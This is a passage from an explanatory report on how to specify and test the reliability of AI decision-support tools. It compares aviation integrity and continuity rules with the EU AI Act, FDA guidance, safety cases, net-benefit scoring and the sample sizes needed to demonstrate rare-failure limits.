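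The second probability is also uncertain, because people may behave differently when errors are rare. Someone who sees one error a month may check less carefully. In the experiments, the AI was wrong in 20% of the income cases, 30% of the later mammograms and half of the written cases given to the physicians who received flawed advice. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that their AI was 90% accurate, but it was right in only 73% of the cases, because a true accuracy of 90% would have made the task too long. They would have needed about 130 cases per person instead of 30 to include the same ten difficult cases.

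A joint score also doesn't show which part failed. In a task with two answers, the following two teams both get 80% of decisions right.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Right answers followed | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong answers overridden | 80% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

Team A's users reject a good tool too often, so they need better reasons to trust it. Team B's users accept everything, so more trust would change nothing. They need a more accurate tool or effective warnings. A buyer who saw only the two scores of 80% could not tell which remedy each team needed.

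Ahn and colleagues point out that even a measure of trust calibration mixes the user's behaviour with the tool's accuracy, since accepting an answer counts as proper trust if the answer is right and as overtrust if it is wrong. If a user accepts 90% of answers regardless of quality, a tool with 80% accuracy produces 18 cases of overtrust per 100 answers. With a tool that is 95% accurate, the number falls to 4.5, although the user is no better at recognising errors. To show whether the user has improved, a tester has to report the share of wrong answers that the user accepted separately from the tool's error rate.

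## What European law and aviation certification require

Air traffic controllers, like nurses reading a risk score, make decisions using data they cannot fully check. European rules set separate integrity and continuity requirements for the aircraft equipment that sends controllers this data. The European Union's AI Act, which will cover many AI decision-support tools, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but gives no figure for any of the three.

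### Integrity and continuity for surveillance equipment

An aircraft's transponder replies to radar signals from the ground. Many transponders also send data such as heading, speed and the altitude the pilot has selected, a service called Mode S enhanced surveillance. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has separate rules for the integrity and continuity of these data. The integrity rule classifies wrong data as a "minor" failure, and the continuity rule allows a loss of the data to be "probable".

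Both words come from a scale aviation engineers use to decide how often a failure may happen. Failures with worse consequences must be less probable.

| Failure condition | Typical consequence | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew or slightly smaller safety margins | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly more work or smaller margins | 1 in 100,000 |
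| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The figures for minor and major failures come from EASA's advisory answers to equipment installers, and the other two come from its general guidance for large aeroplanes. The scale also uses set terms for likelihood. Engineers expect a "probable" failure at least once in each aircraft's life. A "remote" failure is unlikely to happen to any particular aircraft but may happen several times across a fleet, and EASA puts it at 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

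The limits are stricter for ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts the aircraft's satellite-derived position. Controllers can use ADS-B in place of radar to keep aircraft as little as 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart, so EASA treats both a wrong position and a lost one as major failures. The integrity limit is therefore 100 times as strict as the one for heading and speed, although the same transponder may send position, heading and speed.

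Separate EASA guidance covers areas without radar, where aircraft stay at least 5 nautical miles apart. It allows a loss of ADS-B in 2 of every 10,000 flight hours, 20 times as often as the stricter continuity limit. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year could therefore lose the function about once every 20 months, compared with once in 33 years under the stricter limit. EASA may accept equipment that misses the stricter limit, case by case, and can do so without relaxing the integrity limit. It allows no exceptions to the looser limit, which is also in a binding EU regulation.

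EASA also requires the installer's continuity calculation to count every component that contributes to the function, such as the control panel, the position source and the power supply, along with any cause that could disable several of them together. Suppose four components each fail 4 times in a million flight hours. Each is within the limit of 10 in a million, but the function fails 16 times in a million. On the same principle, the maker of the Thai eye-screening tool would have had to count the clinics' internet connections.

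Even in aviation, some requirements rely on judgement. The ADS-B rules require aircraft to have a means of indicating a failure "without undue delay" but set no limit in seconds, whereas ICAO allows 6 seconds for a warning on a precision approach.

### Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, for example in education, employment or law enforcement. It classes others as high-risk because they are regulated products, or safety components of such products, and an outside body must assess them. Many medical decision-support tools will qualify because they are medical devices. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

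According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout its life. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which the provider may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans. In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it.

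The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what else those instructions must contain: the system's intended purpose, any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect its performance, and any that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. A deployer who reads them should know a good deal about the operating conditions.

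Article 14 covers human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it, decide not to use it and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.

None of the three articles mentions availability, continuity, integrity or time-to-alert by name. Some of the duties they impose overlap with those properties, as the table shows.

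| Property | Closest duty in Articles 13 to 15 | What the articles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | An appropriate level, declared in the instructions | A minimum, and a rule on which cases to count |
| Availability | Resilience to faults, and information on maintenance | A minimum share of occasions with a usable output |
| Continuity | Resilience, possibly with backups | A limit on interruptions during a task |
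| Integrity | Disclosure of known risks, and people able to detect anomalies | A limit on unwarned errors, and an explicit duty for the system to warn of them |
| Time-to-alert | None | Any deadline for a warning |
| Operating conditions | Intended purpose, input data and circumstances that affect performance | A duty for the system to detect when it is outside them |

The most serious gap is the lack of a requirement to warn users. A stop button helps only once someone has noticed a problem. Michigan Medicine's staff could switch off their sepsis model, but did so only after weeks of extra alerts. Under an integrity requirement, the software would have had to help detect the problem and warn them.

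A broad reading of the Act would narrow some of the gaps. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against performance disruptions, which could include an outage partway through a task. Article 13 also requires complete information on a system's "limitations of performance". Rejecting a fifth of all photographs is clearly such a limitation, so an authority could reasonably insist that the provider disclose the rejection rate. But a duty to disclose the rate is weaker than a limit on it, and a provider favouring a narrower reading can point out that Article 15 names accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but not availability.

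### Who sets the numbers

For ADS-B, the regulator sets the limits and the manufacturer shows that the equipment meets them. Under the AI Act, the provider proposes the level of performance, and the main check on that choice is a separate duty in Article 9 to identify and manage risks. Under Article 15, the Commission's task is to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods.

This flexibility makes sense because the Act covers systems as different as exam-marking software and cancer detectors, and no single error limit would suit them all. EASA can set numerical requirements for ADS-B because everyone uses the equipment for much the same purpose. But the provider also chooses the accuracy measure, so the maker of a sepsis model might declare only the area under the ROC curve, without a false-alarm rate. The Act requires "relevant" measures, and an authority would have to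 decide whether the area under the curve was enough.

The duty on automation bias is hard to quantify, and the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness alone may achieve little. The deployer also controls many causes of automation bias, such as time pressure and staffing, whereas Article 14 concerns what the provider builds or recommends. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the law to weaken a related duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

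### Application dates and unfinished standards

The Omnibus postponed Articles 13 to 15 without changing them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for systems that are high-risk because of their use, 16 months later than first planned. For AI in regulated products, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

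Systems already on the market will come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly after those dates. The Omnibus explains that one unit sold before the relevant date exempts later units of the same model. A hospital could therefore still buy a sepsis model in 2030 whose provider never had to declare its accuracy under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is less clear how the rules apply to local retraining, because a model that learns from each hospital's records changes its behaviour without necessarily changing its design.

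Medical tools may also become subject to fewer requirements under the Act. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it may limit how the matching parts of Articles 9 to 15 apply to those products.

The delay was meant to allow time for harmonised standards, technical documents that turn the law into testable requirements. A provider who follows one gains a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the system complies with the articles that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for separate specifications on accuracy and on robustness, among other subjects. Any numbers or test methods that apply across Europe will most likely come from these standards.

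Progress has been slow, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final formal vote on a draft if the earlier consultation went well. They described this as an exceptional and temporary measure and said that comments from the consultation would go into the next version. A defect pointed out during the consultation could therefore remain in the first published standard.

By early December 2026, the Commission had cited only one standard in the EU's Official Journal, and citation there is what gives a standard legal effect. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, identifies the standard as EN 18286, which covers quality management under Article 17. A provider can use it to show that its development process is orderly, but there is no harmonised standard for showing that its accuracy is appropriate.

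The draft standard on accuracy and robustness is prEN 18229-2. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, closed comments on it in January 2026 and still lists it as a project. The cybersecurity standard reached the consultation stage in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page gives a publication date of January 2027. In November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the drafting more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her request matters for decision-support tools because a standards committee may settle questions that legislators left open, such as whether an accuracy figure must count refusals.

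### AI in aircraft

Articles 13 to 15 mostly do not apply directly to civil aviation. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act relies on aviation law to incorporate its requirements, as it does for cars and railways. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, and the Omnibus extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. A certified version of the runway-locating network would therefore have to satisfy rules shaped by both aviation law and the Act.

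EASA began turning the Act's requirements into aviation rules in November 2025 with a proposal on AI trustworthiness. The proposal covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them, and deals with human factors, ethics and the assurance of machine learning. EASA's earlier guidance asks developers to define an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which an AI system is designed to work. For a runway network, these might include visibility, time of day, runway type and the angle of approach. The developer then has to show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and that the system can monitor whether it is still within them.

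Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, have been writing a joint standard for developing and certifying machine learning in aviation (EUROCAE ED-324 and SAE ARP6983). They were still drafting it when EASA published its proposal. It is a process standard that covers how developers specify, train and verify a model. An error limit would still come from the function the model performs and the consequences of its failure, as it does for ADS-B.

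### American rules for clinical decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews AI tools that count as medical devices. It can also approve a plan for future changes to a model, so the company does not need a new review for each update. But FDA review does not guarantee that a tool has a full set of requirements. The IDx-DR trial, for example, set no minimum for the share of patients the tool could grade.

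Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, clinical decision-support software is not a device, and so is not reviewed, if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information about a patient or from sources such as guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely mainly on the software. A program that matches a patient's record to a published treatment guideline can qualify, but an eye-screening tool cannot, because it analyses images.

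In its 2022 guidance, the FDA classed software that alerts staff to a life-threatening condition such as sepsis as a device. Hospitals had begun using Epic's first sepsis model four years earlier, without FDA review. The FDA loosened its guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against certain tools that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions.

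The exemption is based on the assumption that a professional who can check a recommendation will do so and catch the errors. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice make that doubtful. If a tool is exempt, the hospital itself has to set any limits on accuracy or on errors the tool gives no warning of.

### Safety cases

Some safety engineers would object to starting from any fixed list of properties. They ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The argument starts with what could go wrong, and a property is required only if it helps control one of those hazards. On this view, copying four properties from satellite navigation could impose limits a tool doesn't need and miss dangers that navigation systems don't have.

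*Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018) examines an automated assistant that takes over some of the second pilot's work on an airliner. Researchers from Honeywell and SRI International carried out the study for NASA. Safety arguments for today's automation rely on handing control back to the crew when something fails. This is harder to justify when the crew is smaller and the assistant does part of the crew's job.

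Alves and colleagues derived the requirements from how two human pilots share tasks and check each other. They sorted the requirements into 11 groups, including monitoring the instruments, communicating with the pilot and with air traffic control, consulting reference material and working through checklists. They also identify the hazard that the pilot may come to believe the aircraft is in a different state from the one the assistant is working from. For instance, the pilot might think the assistant is flying while the assistant operates as if the pilot is. The navigation properties do not cover this hazard, because the aircraft would be in danger even if every number on the display were correct and every system were available.

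The hazard analysis used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), with the lowering of the landing gear as its worked example. In STPA, analysts check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies these to invented examples, treating a hospital alert as if it were a control action.

| How the action can be unsafe | Landing gear | Sepsis alert | Related property |
|---|---|---|---|
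| Missing when needed | The gear stays up for landing | A septic patient triggers no alert | Availability or sensitivity |
| Given when harmful | The gear comes down at too high a speed | A false alert leads to needless treatment | Accuracy and integrity |
| Too early or too late | The gear has no time to lock | The alert comes after treatment begins | Timeliness |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The gear stops halfway | Monitoring ends partway through a shift | Continuity |

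An analysis that starts from hazards thus also yields most of the navigation properties, which is some evidence that they are not specific to navigation. It adds timeliness, which mattered greatly for sepsis alerts. The limits cannot be set from the table alone, because they depend on how much harm each failure would do and how often people would prevent that harm.

A safety case is valid only for the operating conditions it describes. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, advises using an AI system only in environments and contexts where it has been validated. The guidance bases its safety case on ten "pillars", including data, human factors and maintenance. Conventional safety arguments depend on showing that a system behaves predictably across all its functions. The IET acknowledges that AI needs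 different arguments, which engineers have not yet agreed on.

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) applies the idea to medicine. It proposes that hospitals record what each tool may do and under what conditions, and link that record to evidence from where staff use the tool. If a condition stops holding, the tool should withhold, downgrade or suspend its actions. This goes further than the instructions that Article 13 requires. For example, Epic's advice against using early sepsis scores without a blood count works only if the nurse remembers it, but software could withhold the score until the count arrived. The proposal is so far a framework, and Liu and Liu do not claim to have shown that it makes tools more reliable.

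### Arguments written to reach a wanted conclusion

A safety case can fail because its writers usually want the system approved. They choose which hazards, evidence and assumptions to include, and can keep adjusting all three until they support the conclusion the writers want. A long, orderly document may then give a regulator more confidence than the evidence justifies.

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the engineers and officials who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the work largely as paperwork and left many hazards unresolved. A careful analysis could have revealed the design faults that probably caused the fire.

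Independent review reduces the problem, especially if the reviewer's task is to find reasons why the argument might be false. Limits fixed in advance also help. Suppose a developer plans for one unwarned error in 1,000 cases and then measures one in 500. If no limit was agreed, the developer can add a claim that nurses will catch half the errors. But if the tool has exceeded an agreed limit on unwarned errors, it has failed a requirement, and the developer must improve it or openly ask for a looser limit. The claim about nurses would then need its own evidence, such as a trial with planted errors.

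## Whether one better score could replace separate requirements

A limit agreed in advance shows when a tool has failed, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two tools that pass. A hospital might therefore prefer a single score that ranks every tool. Ordinary accuracy cannot serve as that score, because it counts a missed case of sepsis and a false alarm as equally bad and ignores delay. But those faults could be reasons to fix the score instead of adding requirements.

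### A cost for every outcome

Decision theorists rank options by expected utility. The buyer lists everything that could happen, gives each outcome a value, multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = sum of (probability of outcome × value of outcome)

A single expected-utility score can include everything the buyer cares about, with separate penalties for a refusal, a late alert, an interruption halfway through a shift and an error given without warning. If the values and probabilities are right, the tool with the highest score is the best one on balance, and a rule that picks a different tool does worse on average by the buyer's own standards.

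The score also settles whether the option to decline is worth having, which the example of two tools with the same accuracy left open. By declining 40 of its 1,000 requests, Tool B gave up about 13 right answers and avoided about 27 unwarned errors. If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none, declining those requests raises the score when an unwarned error loses more than about half a point. If each refusal loses a point, because the user then has to call a specialist, an error must lose more than about two points for declining to raise the score.

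### Net benefit for two alert tools

The obvious difficulty is finding the values. *Decision curve analysis* by Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced a method for medical tools that needs only the results on a test set and one further number, the risk at which a person would act. Suppose a doctor would order a treatment once a patient's risk of disease reached 10%, but not below that. At 10%, the expected benefit of treating must equal the expected harm:

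10% × benefit of treating a sick patient = 90% × harm of treating a healthy one

The benefit is therefore nine times the harm, so the doctor would accept up to nine false alarms to find one sick patient. For any such risk p, the harm is p ÷ (1 − p) times the benefit. With TP for the number of true positives, FP for the number of false positives and n for the number of patients, this gives a score called net benefit:

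net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The table compares two invented alert tools on 1,000 patients, 100 of them sick.

| | Tool C | Tool D |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients with an alert | 80 | 60 |
| Healthy patients with an alert | 90 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 94% |
| Net benefit if staff act at a risk of 10% | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| Net benefit if staff act at a risk of 40% | 0.020 | 0.047 |

D has the higher accuracy whatever the alert is for, but C has the higher net benefit if staff would act at a 10% risk. The difference of 0.012 is equivalent to 12 extra true positives per 1,000 patients with no extra false alarms. C finds 20 more sick patients than D but also raises 70 more false alarms, or 3.5 for each extra patient found, so the ranking by net benefit changes when the risk at which staff would act reaches 22%.

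Net benefit can also show whether a tool is worth using at all. A hospital that never acts scores zero, and the same formula gives the score for a hospital that acts on every patient. At the alert threshold in the 2021 Michigan validation, Epic's first sepsis model beats both policies only if the lowest risk at which staff would assess a patient is between about 5% and 12%. Staff who would assess patients at a lower risk would do better to assess everyone, and staff who would act only at a higher risk would do better to ignore the alerts. This comparison also answers the question that Epic's objection raised. If the only useful alerts were the 183 for patients whose treatment was late, the alerts would be worthwhile only to staff willing to assess a patient for a 2.6% chance of finding such a case.

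Some specialists in medical statistics support the method. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applied it to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. More extensive surgery is commonly recommended when that risk is at least 10%. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer, the model flagged 414 of the cancers and 164 benign tumours, for a net benefit of 0.44. Extensive surgery for every woman would score 0.43. The model misses 20 cancers but spares 296 women unnecessary extensive surgery, which is a small gain because the 10% threshold weights one missed cancer the same as nine unnecessary operations.

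Van Calster and colleagues also give a reason to distrust separate limits. They see no basis in decision theory for requiring at least 90% sensitivity, because the right sensitivity depends on how common the disease is and how many more false alarms come with finding the last few cases. Suppose that, among 100 sick patients and 900 healthy ones, one tool finds 89 of the sick with 10 false alarms, while another finds 91 with 360 false alarms. A 90% limit would reject the first tool and accept the second, even though the first has the higher net benefit for staff who act at a risk of 10% (0.088 compared with 0.051).

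A single score would have to be chosen carefully, though. Van Calster and colleagues examined 32 performance measures and checked, among other things, whether each is proper, meaning that a model with the correct probabilities gets the best expected score. Accuracy is improper unless staff would act at a risk of exactly 50%. The probabilities from ADNEX, for example, were too low, and there were 23% more cancers than predicted. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, every strictly proper measure improved, but nearly all the improper summaries of right and wrong classifications got markedly worse, so a developer who judged the correction by accuracy would have rejected it.

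### The argument from better models

Another argument for a single score is that better models will make separate requirements unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues, who go on to answer this argument, explain that an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and is also perfectly calibrated if it always claims certainty. They note a parallel with fairness, since a classifier that makes no errors cannot make more of them for one group of people than for another.

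They reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy. Below that, two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in different ways, as the steady and erratic agents did. They also expect current models to stay below perfect accuracy because researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. That prediction is the weaker part of the reply, because a hospital cares about errors on its own patients, and a harder benchmark does not make those errors more frequent.

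A tool can be accurate enough to meet an integrity limit without being perfect. Unwarned errors cannot outnumber all errors, so a tool that is wrong on fewer than 1 request in 10,000 meets a limit of 1 unwarned error in 10,000 requests even if it never warns anyone. A tool that is 99% accurate would need to warn users about at least 99 of every 100 errors to meet the same limit. Better models could therefore make a separate warning system unnecessary for easy tasks with lenient limits.

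Accuracy does not guarantee availability or continuity. A model that is always right is no help when the clinic's internet connection fails. Someone also has to show that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000 under the relevant operating conditions, which takes as many test cases as checking the integrity limit directly.

### What an average trades away

Expected utility is harder to fault in principle, but it needs measurable probabilities and values that users agree on. Values differ even among specialists doing the same job. When researchers asked clinicians from several countries about ADNEX, the cancer risk at which they would choose extensive surgery ranged from 5% to 40%. A clinician who chooses 5% accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, compared with 1.5 for one who chooses 40%.

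Vickers and Elkin's method plots net benefit against the risk at which people would act, so each clinician can read off the relevant value. One graph is enough for one ratio of harms. A buyer who also weighs the harms of refusals, delays, interruptions and unwarned errors separately has too many ratios for a graph and must calculate the score from the rate of each outcome. The developer therefore has to measure and publish those rates separately, even for a buyer who intends to combine them. The remaining dispute is whether anyone should set a separate limit on each rate.

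One reason to keep the requirements separate is that a combined score lets a gain in one property offset a loss in another. For example, if a developer updates a tool so that it declines fewer requests, the gain in availability could raise the combined score even if accuracy falls.

| Per 1,000 requests | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 900 | 960 |
| Refusals, with notice | 95 | 30 |
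| Unwarned errors | 5 | 10 |
| Score if an unwarned error costs 10 points | 850 | 860 |
| Score if an unwarned error costs 15 points | 825 | 810 |

If the right penalty for an error is 10 points, the update is an improvement, and a defender of the single score would say that blocking it does harm. But few hospitals could explain why the penalty should be 10 points and not 15, and the decision depends on that choice. The people who gain from the extra answers are also mostly different from the people harmed by the extra errors. A limit of 5 unwarned errors per 1,000 requests would block the update under either penalty. The limit may sometimes block a good update, but it avoids relying on a doubtful estimate.

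In principle, expected utility gives rare severe failures their full weight, unlike a plain average of success rates, but a test may contain none of them. Suppose a tool earns one point per request but fails catastrophically once in 10,000 requests, losing 10,000 points each time. Its expected utility is about zero. A test on 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe and giving a perfect average score of 1. If it contains one, the average is about −9. Neither result is close to the true value. A limit on the probability of catastrophe does not make the failure easier to observe, but it defines which probability the tester must bound, and so how large the test must be.

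Reporting results separately also helps developers see what to repair. Van Calster and colleagues endorse net benefit but still want developers to report the area under the ROC curve, a graph of calibration and a graph of the predicted risks for people with and without the disease. Net benefit can fall because a model ranks patients badly or because its probabilities are too low. To improve the ranking, developers need more information about each patient, but they can often correct the probabilities with a simple adjustment, as they did for ADNEX.

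However, the separate figures cannot always show which model to use. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* gives the example of two models for prostate cancer. One had the larger area under the curve (0.67 against 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated, so a doctor who knew only those facts could not tell which model would lead to better decisions.

### Choosing a tool and permitting its use

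A ranking helps a buyer choose between tools, but it is not enough for a regulator to decide whether to permit one. The best tool available may still be too dangerous, or the second best may also be acceptable.

A partial defence of the single score is to permit any tool that does better than present practice. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) give a supporting example in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Human surgeons fail fairly often at some tasks, so even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients. A limit copied from aviation would keep that robot out of hospitals and leave patients worse off.

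A regulator decides for many hospitals, where errors have different consequences, and for patients who had no say in choosing the tool. Hospitals can disagree about exactly how bad a missed cancer is and still check whether a tool meets the same limit. That limit can be based on the total harm that people are prepared to accept. Littlewood and Strigini explain the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours in this way. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it allows about a 10% chance of one or more such failures. Similarly, if 100 hospitals each used a tool on 100 patients a day, a limit of 1 unwarned error in 10,000 would allow 365 such errors a year. A regulator could ask doctors and patients whether that number was tolerable.

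Limits and a score can work together. The regulator sets limits on the failures that matter most, and each buyer ranks the tools that meet those limits according to its own estimated losses. The limits will occasionally exclude the tool with the highest expected utility, but they prevent a buyer that misjudges its losses from choosing a tool with an intolerable rate of errors that come without warning.

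### Sound tools that fail a long list of tests

Every additional limit is another chance to reject a tool that deserves to pass. Suppose each test wrongly fails a sound tool 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that a sound tool fails at least one of five is:

1 − 0.95⁵ = 23%

If each test independently had a 5% chance of failing a sound tool, the tool would have a 46% chance of failing at least one of 12 tests, the number of metrics that Rabanser and colleagues use for agents. *AI metrics taxonomy aims to standardise medical evaluation* describes a list of 207 metrics for medical AI. Nobody proposes making them all compulsory, but a sound tool would pass all 207 such tests only about once in 40,000 attempts.

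Sound tools are wrongly rejected less often if the tests tend to fail together. If the same unlucky sample of patients caused all five failures, the chance of a wrong rejection would stay at 5%, the rate for a single test. A regulator can also loosen each test. If each wrongly failed a sound tool only 1% of the time, five independent tests would reject it 4.9% of the time, but each test would need about 50% more cases to remain as good at catching bad tools.

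A long list of requirements can also include properties that users don't want, an objection that Rabanser and colleagues accept about their own metrics. A company that runs a coding agent automatically wants the same request to produce the same result, but someone using a tool to think of new ideas would be disappointed to get the same ideas every time. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to drop the dimensions that conflict with their purpose.

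Each requirement needs a measure that suits the system. Littlewood and Strigini would specify a failure rate for a system that controls a dangerous process continuously, and a probability of failure on demand for an emergency shutdown system. Availability suits an airline reservation system, where losses grow with the length of the outage. It is less suitable for air traffic control, where they think frequent short outages are probably more dangerous than occasional long ones.

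### How many tests a rare failure needs

The strictest limits on a list are usually the hardest to test. If a tool fails with probability p on each case, the chance that it gets through n independent cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

highest failure rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

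| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 5 million (a Category I approach) | 15 million |

A single failure during the test raises the number of cases required from 30,000 to about 47,000. A tool that meets the limit can also fail the test. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 cases, a tool that fails once in 20,000 has half the allowed failure rate, but only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

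In safety-critical engineering, measuring reliability by testing can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

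Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because testing reveals the most frequent faults first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time had to grow almost twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, for the average time between failures to grow less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054 units. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from before the repair may no longer apply.

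Even in aviation, the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours excludes software faults, according to Littlewood and Strigini, and the industry relied on a prescribed development process for software instead. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back after 20 years, they recall saying that the industry required a very low failure probability and then accepted a method that could not demonstrate it. Some people called that description a caricature. They add that engineers still disagreed about what following the recommended practices in IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, proves about the finished system. A company that follows a harmonised standard under the AI Act could face the same question.

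Many decision-support tools can be tested faster than flight software. Butler and Finelli point out that testing is quick if a system receives inputs rarely and each test is short. Their flight system handled ten inputs a second. For a system with one input a day and tests lasting a tenth of a second, the million years of testing would shrink to about 16 months. At that speed, a diagnostic model could work through 30,000 stored cases in 50 minutes.

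Checking the answers takes much longer. If a specialist needed five minutes per case, 30,000 cases would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's full-time work. The reference answers would also have to be extremely accurate. If one in 1,000 were wrong, the test set would contain 30 mistakes, ten times the number of real failures expected from a tool exactly at the limit. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the reference answers could be trusted.

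### Redundancy, monitoring and field data

Using two tools could reduce the number of test cases a hospital needs, but only if the tools' errors are independent. Suppose each tool is wrong in 1 case in 100, and the hospital acts without further checks only when they agree. With independent errors, both would be wrong in 1 case in 10,000, and 300 failure-free cases would be enough to support the 1-in-100 figure for each tool. But if the same patients are difficult for both, the tools could be wrong together in as many as 1 case in 100. The hospital would therefore have to measure the rate of joint errors directly, which again takes 30,000 cases.

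Experiments with ordinary software give good reason to expect joint errors. In one, described by Butler and Finelli, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs. On average, each version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000, but several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Other researchers confirmed the result. A second version still catches some of the first one's errors, but nobody can calculate the benefit by multiplying the two failure rates. Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, report continuing controversy about the benefits and treat a second version as a way to reduce risk when the quality of either one is uncertain.

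If a tool is wrong in 1 case in 100 and a monitor that warns of errors misses 1 in every 100 of them, the tool will be wrong without warning in 1 case in 10,000. To show that the monitor misses no more than 1 error in 100, a developer needs to test it on about 300 errors and have it catch them all. The tool would take about 30,000 cases to make that many errors naturally, so the monitor reduces the number of cases needed for testing only if the developer can produce errors on purpose. Planted errors, like those in the runway tests and the trials with physicians, are easy to produce but may be easier to detect than the tool's own. A monitor that catches more errors by raising more alarms also reduces availability.

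Field data can supply the number of cases that laboratory tests cannot. A hospital that used a tool on 100 patients a day would reach 30,000 cases in ten months, and 100 such hospitals would reach that total in three days. But only cases that somebody checks help to establish the error rate. Of the more than 600,000 people whom Google's eye-screening tool had screened in India, researchers checked 4,537 and found no severe case that got an all-clear. If the specialists' grades were right, this supports an upper limit of about 1 such error in 1,500 patients. The limit would be about 1 in 200,000 if researchers had checked all 600,000 and found no such errors.

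Field results can also mislead because the tool affects what happens to patients. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a prediction model can have good discrimination or calibration after hospitals adopt it and still harm patients. For example, a model might predict that a certain kind of patient will do badly even with treatment. If doctors then withhold the treatment, those patients do badly and the prediction appears correct. A trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without the tool could reveal this harm, but neither a single score based on predictions nor a list of limits on them would.

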